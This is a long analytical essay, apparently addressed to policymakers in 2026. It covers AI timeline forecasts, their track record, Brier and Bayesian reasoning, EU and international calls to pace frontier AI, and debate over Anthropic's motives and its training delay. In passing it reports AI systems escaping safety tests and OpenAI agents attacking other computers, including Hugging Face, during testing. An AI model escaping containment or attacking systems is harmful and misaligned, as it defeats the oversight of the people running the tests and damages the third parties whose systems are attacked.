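The speech probably did little harm. A more flexible budget is a good idea if AI is advancing quickly or if nobody knows how quickly it is advancing. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) are more concerned about policies that cost a lot of money. They quote the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expected the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and they criticize the EU's aim of tripling its data center capacity within five to seven years. They note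 that data centers already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. But the case for more data centers doesn't depend only on whether AGI is near, because Europe might want them just to run the AI that already exists.

Combs notes in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that von der Leyen had also called for precautions, including an industry code of conduct in 2023. In 2025, though, she used the forecast to argue for flexible spending. She did not argue that the technology itself should slow down until a year later.

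### The Commission's position in September 2026

On 11 September 2026, the day after Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, Sabah's *AB'den yapay zeka için küresel kurallar çağrısı* (2026) reported that European Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen wanted global rules to address AI's risks. Five days later, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen used her annual State of the Union address to call for pacing the development of frontier models. She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

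On 22 September the Commission joined leaders and ministers from 21 countries in a joint statement, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories, who included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, asked for three things:

- Companies should have to test models before releasing them, and should give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks.
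- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN members should consider a new international body to set standards and check compliance. It would also bring countries together when AI crossed agreed thresholds of capability.

The signatories had better evidence than von der Leyen had offered in May 2025. They mentioned warnings from scientists and executives, but began with incidents that had already happened, such as AI systems escaping safety tests and breaking into real computers. Their call for outside experts also answered part of the scientists' complaint, because a government with its own experts doesn't have to take Altman's word for what a model can do. The thresholds concerned capabilities, so the signatories didn't have to agree on a date.

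European Council President António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, made a similar appeal at the UN that week. The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026) reports that he wanted the UN to have a "central role" in setting standards and did not want a few large companies to regulate the industry.

The statement was weakened by the absence of the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. The UK, France, Japan and India hadn't signed either. The EU can still set conditions for selling AI to 450 million people, and companies usually want to keep that market, but this gives it less power over what happens inside a laboratory in California before a model goes on sale. OpenAI's agents attacked other computers during a test, so a rule requiring testing before release would not have prevented the attack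 unless it also covered how companies contain models during testing.

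## How accurate past forecasts have been

Officials can now check many forecasts against events, including von der Leyen's for 2026. Those who distrust the companies can cite Elon Musk's 2024 prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, while those who trust them can cite mathematics, where AI has done things that most researchers thought were decades away. A fair test has to cover company leaders, independent forecasters and skeptics, and count the failures.

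How accurate past forecasts look depends heavily on which ones are graded. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades "the loudest public predictions about AI", had settled five by September and marked only one as correct. Loud predictions tend to be bold, so many fail. Todd (2026) looked mainly at test scores and revenue over 18 months and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. This conclusion is convenient for Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also marks several of his own forecasts as too slow.

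The table below uses both sources and two groups' reviews of their own forecasts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a tournament the institute ran in 2022. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), covers the scenario *AI 2027*, which they helped write. The last row comes from *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a skeptical post from late 2025 addressed to effective altruists, whose movement funds much of the work on AI risk. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting world events.

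| Who and when | Prediction or claim | What happened | Verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI makes radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Hospitals still want more radiologists | Too fast | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | AI reached it in July 2025 | Too slow | Forecasting Research Institute |
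| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | No such AI existed | Too fast | AI Forecast Ledger |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054 (median) | AI solved one in September 2026 | Too slow | Todd |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Coding agents spread quickly, but agents for everyday errands didn't | Half right | AI Forecast Ledger, which marks it "missed" |
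| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | True of many teams at Anthropic, but not of programming in general | Too fast | *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion | Too slow | Todd |
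| Todd, March 2025 | Most of the economy continues "pretty much as normal for a while" | No large effect on output or employment by October 2026 | Right | Todd |
| Gary Marcus, on a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt | Schmidt's prediction of great advances in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | The advances came within about 15 months | Too slow | Todd |
| A skeptic, late 2025 | AI "can't do much that's practically useful" for business customers | OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026 | Too slow | *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*; revenue from Todd |

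### Company leaders and skeptics

Of the three company leaders, Musk missed by the most. In July 2023 he told the chairman of a congressional subcommittee that AGI was five to six years away. Within a year he shortened that forecast, and the shorter one proved wrong. Fox News' *House committee experts bash Elon Musk's predictions for AI* describes a July 2023 hearing where one witness called the original forecast "aspirational", another said AGI was "obviously not five years" away, and the third, Alexandr Wang, called AGI a "distraction" from applying existing AI. Wang, now at Meta, has since warned that superintelligence is coming soon. The five years end in July 2028, so it is too early to say whether Musk or the witnesses were right about the original forecast.

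Amodei's forecast about code was wrong at first and then partly came true. In September 2025, when it came due, he said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, and later added that this meant many teams, not everyone. The skeptical post fairly treats this as a way of avoiding an admission of error, since the forecast had been about code in general. By June 2026, though, he could say that models wrote most of the code at the big AI companies, so the forecast had become roughly true of a few leading firms about nine months late.

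Altman forecast that AI agents "may" join the workforce, so his accuracy depends on how much weight that word is given. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year, so some agents had clearly joined the workforce. But agents that book trips or order food struggled to find users.

Todd suggests assuming that events will take one to three times as long as company leaders predict, so something forecast for six months away would arrive in six to 18. Amodei said in January 2026 that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, which this rule would correct to between early 2027 and early 2032. The rule is based on a small number of short-term forecasts, and nobody can yet test it on anything as big as superintelligence. But even early 2032 is soon by the standards of lawmaking.

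Claims in 2025 that progress had stalled were less accurate than the company leaders' forecasts. Krishnan and Sacks made theirs in August 2025, just before a year of very fast improvement. The skeptical post relied on a more careful argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, who had calculated that one training method, reinforcement learning, would need a million times as much total computing power to produce another leap as large as those between earlier GPT models. Ord may have been right about that method, but companies were also improving how they trained models on text, giving models more computing time before they answered, and improving the software that let them act as agents. Todd finds that all three kept working.

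Skeptics were more accurate about the economy. Like most forecasters, including Todd, they expected no large effect by now. The post also predicted that an AI investment bubble would burst, but it gave no date, so the prediction can't be proven wrong.

### Tournaments and expert panels

Famous people's predictions make a poor sample, because journalists remember the extreme ones. Tournaments ask many people the same questions in advance and publish all the answers. In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Four of the questions that have since resolved were about AI's performance on tests. Across those four, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field had given them 24.6%.

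Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study were pessimistic about some technologies but too optimistic about others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. The institute found that individual participants failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. An official without time to study AI could therefore reasonably start from the trend and ask for a good reason to depart from it.

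One-year forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, most with some experience in AI, who predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
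| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were inclined to expect fast progress. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet they underestimated hacking ability and revenue. Their near-perfect FrontierMath forecast also makes them look more accurate than they were. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% in December 2024, while the survey was open. The median forecast made before then was for less than 24% by the end of 2025, so o3 had passed it a year early.

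Scores on FrontierMath then rose much faster. When Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest problems, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Todd had predicted a score of 32% on the main benchmark by the end of 2026, higher than most of his panel predicted, but AI reached 94% by September. He attributes part of the error to thinking in percentage points, which makes a rise from 2% to 4% look small. That rise is a doubling, and on a steady trend the next doublings lead to 8%, 16% and 32%.

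At least one forecast correctly picked 2026 as the year AI would reach 80% on FrontierMath. In July 2025, traders in a small play-money market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, gave that year a 41% chance, higher than any other year.

Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems had the largest errors. AI solved one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that its median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or helping substantially, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035 in a copy stored in June 2026, though only 17 people had answered and the question requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

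Murphy and colleagues report that most of the panel's forecasts also fell far short of company leaders' predictions. In 2025 an official could reasonably have treated this as expert evidence against the companies. That evidence is weaker now because the same experts underestimated the pace of progress on several of the questions that can be checked.

Expert forecasts of AI progress were too slow again in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts its panel made between 20 April and 11 May. One question was about METR's time horizon, the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a person. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open,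 METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The median expert in that survey still placed AGI in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. These dates are late partly because the survey defined AGI so demandingly. The AI had to outperform nine in ten professionals in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost, and most of the panel had to agree that it existed.

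Experts have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared a survey of 352 AI scientists with what had happened six years later and judged their dates for 32 milestones "just right". An analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. In general, people underestimate how well AI will do on tests and have a mixed record of predicting its other effects. The main exception is revenue, which has exceeded almost every forecast.

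None of these results directly tests a forecast of superintelligence. Someone could predict next year's scores perfectly and still be wrong about how much they matter. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no connection to people's estimates of long-term risk. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of the field.

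### Scoring a forecast with the Brier score

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

For the Olympiad gold medal, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives a score of (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% gives (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84. Across the four AI questions, the superforecasters average 0.82 and the experts 0.58, both worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But all four events happened, so answering 100% every time would have scored a perfect 0. A fair average would also include events that didn't happen. Across all the resolved questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups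 were about equally accurate.

A skeptic can also have an excellent Brier score until superintelligence arrives, which is when the forecast matters. Suppose two officials estimate each January the probability that superintelligence will arrive that year, and it arrives in the fifth year.

| Official's yearly answer | Score in each of years 1–4 | Score in year 5 | Five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
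| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The second official ends up with the better score, even though after four years the first has never been wrong and the second looks like an alarmist.

Most company leaders' forecasts can't be scored because they don't include probabilities. Amodei gave powerful AI "a decent chance" of arriving within one to two years. If it doesn't arrive, his Brier score would be a respectable 0.09 if he meant 30%, but a poor 0.49 if he meant 70%. Officials who want to hold him to the forecast should ask him for a probability now.

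### How the AI Futures Project and Sentinel changed their dates

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, publishes probabilities and revises them often. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, and many readers took this as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because superhuman AI might arrive decades after 2027 but could not arrive decades before it.

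The early dates below come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the spring revision comes from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The forecasts use different milestones over time. An "automated coder" is an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human programmers. A "superhuman AI researcher" can replace a company's entire human research staff, even if they are the best in the world.

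| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI or an "intelligence explosion" | Kokotajlo's median is 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028, moved from late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
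| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors think it will likely arrive in 2027 |

The later dates had some justification. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the rapid takeoff they had described for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) still thought their dates had moved only slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

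The large change came less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed progress by much. Such AI would be close to superintelligence. Their main reason was METR's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

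The forecasters admit that their model was wrong and that they don't yet know why. They published in a hurry and warned of possible errors, although several simpler calculations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The episode is evidence against the charge that such groups only ever postpone their predictions, and evidence that their stated ranges have been too narrow. An official who had planned around the January date would have lost about three years of preparation time by November, and the next revision could just as easily move the date later.

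*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) describes how Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The story appeared nine days after the AI Futures Project's update. The two groups follow the same evidence, so their agreement counts for less than if they had used separate information.

### Is superintelligence always a few years away?

Many skeptics think the exact dates hardly matter because the prediction never comes true, and the record so far supports them. In 1965, two accomplished researchers with no AI company to promote made forecasts that failed. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes one of them, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within 20 years. The other, the mathematician I. J. Good, thought an "ultraintelligent machine" would probably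 exist before the end of the century.

A skeptical post from late 2025 compares current AI forecasts to Musk's promises of self-driving Teslas, which for about seven years were always about a year away. It notes that the median date for AGI on Metaculus slipped from 2030 to 2033 during 2025, and jokes that at that rate the median would reach 2057 by 2033.

A predicted date that keeps receding can be a sign of bad forecasting, but it can also recede when the forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose superintelligence has a constant 20% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived is 80% after one year, 64% after two, 51% after three and 41% after four, so the median wait is just over three years. If it hasn't arrived after three years, the median wait is still just over three years. The forecaster's date therefore moves back by a year for every year that passes without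 superintelligence.

| Years without superintelligence | Chance of this if the true rate is 20% a year |
|---|---|
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 1% |

If each forecast is given a 20% chance of coming true, five misses in a row are unremarkable, but ten are a reason for serious doubt. After 20 misses, hardly anyone should still believe the 20% figure.

Missed forecasts should still change an official's view gradually. If an official initially thinks the annual chance of superintelligence is equally likely to be 20% or 2%, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 27% after five years without superintelligence, and to 12% after ten. Skeptics rightly complain about people who never adjust for the misses, but it is also an error to drop the probability to zero after the first few.

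The arithmetic takes into account only whether superintelligence has arrived, and leaves out what officials can learn in the meantime from how capable AI has become. People had more reason to doubt Simon's failed forecast with each year that machines remained unable to do most human work. Since 2022, some forecasts have also missed, but AI has gained a series of abilities sooner than most experts expected.

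Whether the expected wait is getting shorter is a better test of forecasts than the number of misses. The wait shortens only if the predicted date slips by less than a year each year. On Metaculus it did not shorten during 2025, but Sarma and colleagues report that over a longer period it had fallen from 50 years to five. In August 2025 Anthropic's forecast was late 2026 or 2027. By June 2026 Amodei was saying it would take another year or two, which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. The forecast date had slipped by six to eight months in ten months, so the wait had become only slightly shorter.

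## Whose interests the forecasts and the doubts serve

When officials can't judge a forecast by the forecaster's record, they often look at the forecaster's motives. Anthropic is the best test case because its chief executive has issued the most detailed warnings and because in November 2026 it completed the largest initial public offering (first sale of shares to the public) in history. Officials' own motives can be tested in the same way.

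### What investors were buying

The sums below come from Anthropic (2026), Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026), and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The order of events matters later, in estimating how much the training delay cost.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Anthropic announces a private funding round | $65 billion, at a valuation of $965 billion |
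| June | Elon Musk's SpaceX goes public | $75 billion |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* | |
| 26 October | Anthropic files its prospectus | |
| 18 November | Anthropic prices its shares at $83 | Valuation of $1.5 trillion |
| 20 November | Anthropic closes the sale | $119.5 billion |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the training delay | |

The $119.5 billion includes $26 billion from seven technology companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Several sell chips or computing power to AI companies, so they gain when Anthropic spends more.

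Forecasting that superintelligence will arrive soon helps an AI company raise money, because investors pay more for profits they expect sooner. Suppose superintelligence would earn its owner $1 trillion in one year, and an investor wants a 15% annual return (both numbers are invented). The investor would pay about $660 billion today for that profit if it came in 2029, but only about $160 billion if it came in 2039. An executive who persuades investors to expect it ten years earlier therefore makes that profit about four times as valuable to them.

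Anthropic also has bills it can pay only if it grows very fast. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That equals about 12 years of sales at its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. A forecast that superintelligence is near makes these commitments look prudent. It also makes a company's requests for power stations, or for export controls on China, sound more urgent to a government.

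Anthropic's prospectus is a better guide to what the company believes than an interview is, because investors can sue over false statements in it. According to Mowshowitz, the company presents "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as its core business plan and claims it will lose to its rivals without it. The same process is what makes the forecast timelines so short.

Officials can learn less about danger from the prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of damage so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. But companies list every risk they can think of, because shareholders sue over any left out. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down and tried to sound like a normal company. If he is right, that would be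 a strange choice for a company that raised fears mainly to sell shares.

Companies also spend money on politics, though not all on the same side. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

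### The argument for regulatory capture

In September Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators such as METR roughly the same access as employees. Then, with government support, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

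Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that slowing the "frontier" is a phrase that "functions like a moat". No part of the argument requires Amodei to be lying.

A slowdown benefits whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was ahead and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei still thinks the pause that others proposed in 2023, when OpenAI led, "made little sense", because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. His explanation is reasonable, but a company that only wanted to protect its position would also have opposed a pause when it was behind and supported one when it was ahead.

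If the government permitted it, an agreement to slow down could also save the leading companies a lot of money, because they could spend less on racing one another. Antitrust law normally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". He writes that coordinated pacing would give the companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

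Compliance costs could also burden smaller developers more than Anthropic. Suppose the new rules cost every developer $20 million a year, another invented figure. That is about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 40% for a startup with $50 million in sales. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would force more change on its competitors than on Anthropic. The export controls that Amodei wants to keep would hold back Chinese companies.

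Lawmakers can remove some of these advantages by exempting companies below a certain size and letting a public agency choose the evaluators. An official who suspects regulatory capture can therefore write the same protections in a way that helps Anthropic less, rather than accepting Amodei's plan as it is or ignoring it.

### Evidence against capture

Regulatory capture explains Anthropic's position better than it explains its rivals'. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that both men backed Amodei's call on the day he published it. Trent names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as another supporter. If Anthropic was winning, a rule that preserved the companies' ranking would have hurt all three rivals. They might still gain together by keeping newcomers out, and a friendly post required no sacrifice. Brockman's donations also suggest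 that OpenAI's leaders didn't all want stricter rules.

Altman raised the idea before Amodei did. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, he said that OpenAI had paused its model training and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI researchers also signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

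Warning about superintelligence is not simply good business, or more of the industry would do it. Nvidia's chief executive dismissed the September warnings as fearmongering. His company sells chips to nearly every AI developer, so a slowdown would reduce its sales, while public alarm would give it no advantage over rivals. His dismissal is therefore about as self-interested as Amodei's warning.

Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, before he had Anthropic to protect. Some of his proposals would also be awkward for a company that wanted only to keep out competitors. In November he asked for the government to have the power to block the training and internal use of frontier models, as well as their release. That would let officials stop Anthropic's most valuable project, and he proposed it while the president was mocking him.

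Other skeptics make almost the opposite accusation. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says of an earlier Anthropic proposal, "I don’t think it’s a genuine call to slow down." He thinks Amodei wants to continue at full speed. An official can't easily hold both views, because if Amodei secretly wants to go as fast as possible, he has little reason to seek a binding speed limit.

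### What Jacob Coxon gave up

Employees have less to gain from barriers to competition than their company does, and those who leave may have nothing to gain. The best-known case is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he had worked there for four months and that his shares would have vested after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her.

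The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) instead refers to three years at the lab, perhaps because it includes Coxon's earlier time at OpenAI. The difference matters because after three years at Anthropic he would have kept some shares and given up much less. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but a public scare about AI was more likely to reduce their value than increase it.

His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he was right, because Anthropic has thousands of employees, and in a group that large a few would probably quit in alarm even if the danger were small. It isn't evidence of misconduct, since he told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He was worried about what competition would make it do later.

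The reaction of a colleague who stayed may be more informative. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Trent reports that Hubinger put the chance of such a catastrophe above 10% within ten years. Companies don't usually want a senior scientist to announce weeks before a share sale that they have no plan, so Hubinger's reply was probably not marketing.

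### How much a statement should change a belief

An official can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much any of this should count. The rule multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how many times more likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

The numbers in this example are invented. An official thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence will arrive within five years, so it arrives in 20 out of 100 possible worlds. Company leaders have reasons to predict it whether or not it is coming. They do so in 90% of the worlds where it arrives and 60% of the worlds where it doesn't, which makes the prediction 1.5 times as likely if it is true. That gives 18 worlds with a correct prediction and 48 with a wrong one. After hearing the prediction, the official should raise the estimate to 18 out of 66, or about 27%.

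Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence is coming soon. Leaders of AI companies then do something very expensive that would make sense only if they expected it. This is a costly signal, an act that would be too expensive for someone who didn't believe the claim. Suppose leaders do this in 60% of the cases where superintelligence is coming and in 10% of the cases where it isn't. Out of 100 cases, they would do it in 12 of the 20 where it is coming and in 8 of the 80 where it isn't. The official's estimate therefore rises from 20% to 60%.

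| What the official learns | How many times likelier if superintelligence is coming | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| Something the leaders would say in any case | 1 | 20% |
| A prediction from people who gain by making it | 1.5 | 27% |
| Proof that the leaders sincerely believe it | 2 | 33% |
| A costly signal | 6 | 60% |

The third row shows the limit of arguments about sincerity. Suppose company leaders would sincerely expect superintelligence in 90% of the worlds where it is coming, but also in 45% of the worlds where it isn't, because optimists tend to start AI companies. Even conclusive proof of their sincerity would then only double the odds that superintelligence is coming. For a costly signal to multiply the odds by six, the leaders must also be good at judging whether it is coming. The main evidence of that ability is their past forecasts, which had mixed accuracy.

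An official should also avoid counting the same evidence more than once. If Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis had each reached their view independently, and each prediction multiplied the odds by 1.5, the four together would raise a 20% probability to 56%. But they watch the same results, hire from the same small group of people and read one another's essays, so their combined statements are stronger evidence than one prediction but much weaker than four independent ones.

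### How costly was the training delay?

Of the companies' actions so far, the delay Amodei announced on 30 November looks the most expensive. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to make its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, harder to steal. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says no incident prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

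Forecasters who want a much longer slowdown were less impressed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed.

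Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop its successors. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept up a 14-day wait throughout a takeoff, it would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Using the same group's takeoff model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. All of these delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

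The figure of two to three days measures the delay's safety benefit, but the delay's commercial cost to Anthropic is what matters for judging whether Amodei believes his own forecast. A six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead over a competitor and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives.

That cost is hard to estimate, even roughly. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $7.8 billion in six weeks. If the new model increased revenue by 20%, an invented figure, a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion, which is only about 1.3% of what the company had raised ten days before. The loss would be much larger if customers moved to OpenAI during the delay and stayed there.

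Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85, according to Reuters (cited in Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). At the number of shares implied by the IPO valuation, that added roughly $130 billion to the company's value. Shares move for many reasons, and some investors may have thought that a more careful Anthropic was less likely to have an accident. But an act that makes a company's owners richer isn't a costly signal in the usual sense.

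The timing also reduced the risk, because Anthropic had already sold its shares. The same announcement in October might have endangered the offering. Amodei also had little reason to fear a shareholder vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share that he and the other founders control carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board.

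Still, the delay should count for something. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but five weeks later it did, at least slightly. A company that wanted only good publicity could have published the essay without postponing anything. But outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic was ready for the training run or would otherwise have started it in November. A reasonable official might treat the delay as about twice as likely if Anthropic's fears are justified than if they aren't. That makes it stronger evidence than another essay, but much weaker than the evidence in the example, where the ratio was six. A six-month delay, announced before the IPO and confirmed by evaluators, would have deserved much more weight.

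### What officials gain from doubt

Many officials who ask whether Amodei's forecasts serve his interests don't ask the same about their own doubts. Doubt is convenient for them because a government that accepts that superintelligence may be near and dangerous has to take difficult action.

The Trump administration wants to stay ahead of China. If a race could end with both countries losing control of their AI, Trump would have to slow down or negotiate, and both are harder than promising to win. A forecast that superintelligence is near doesn't cause him this problem, because it is also an argument for racing. That may be one reason the administration's senior skeptics said so little about the date in the autumn of 2026.

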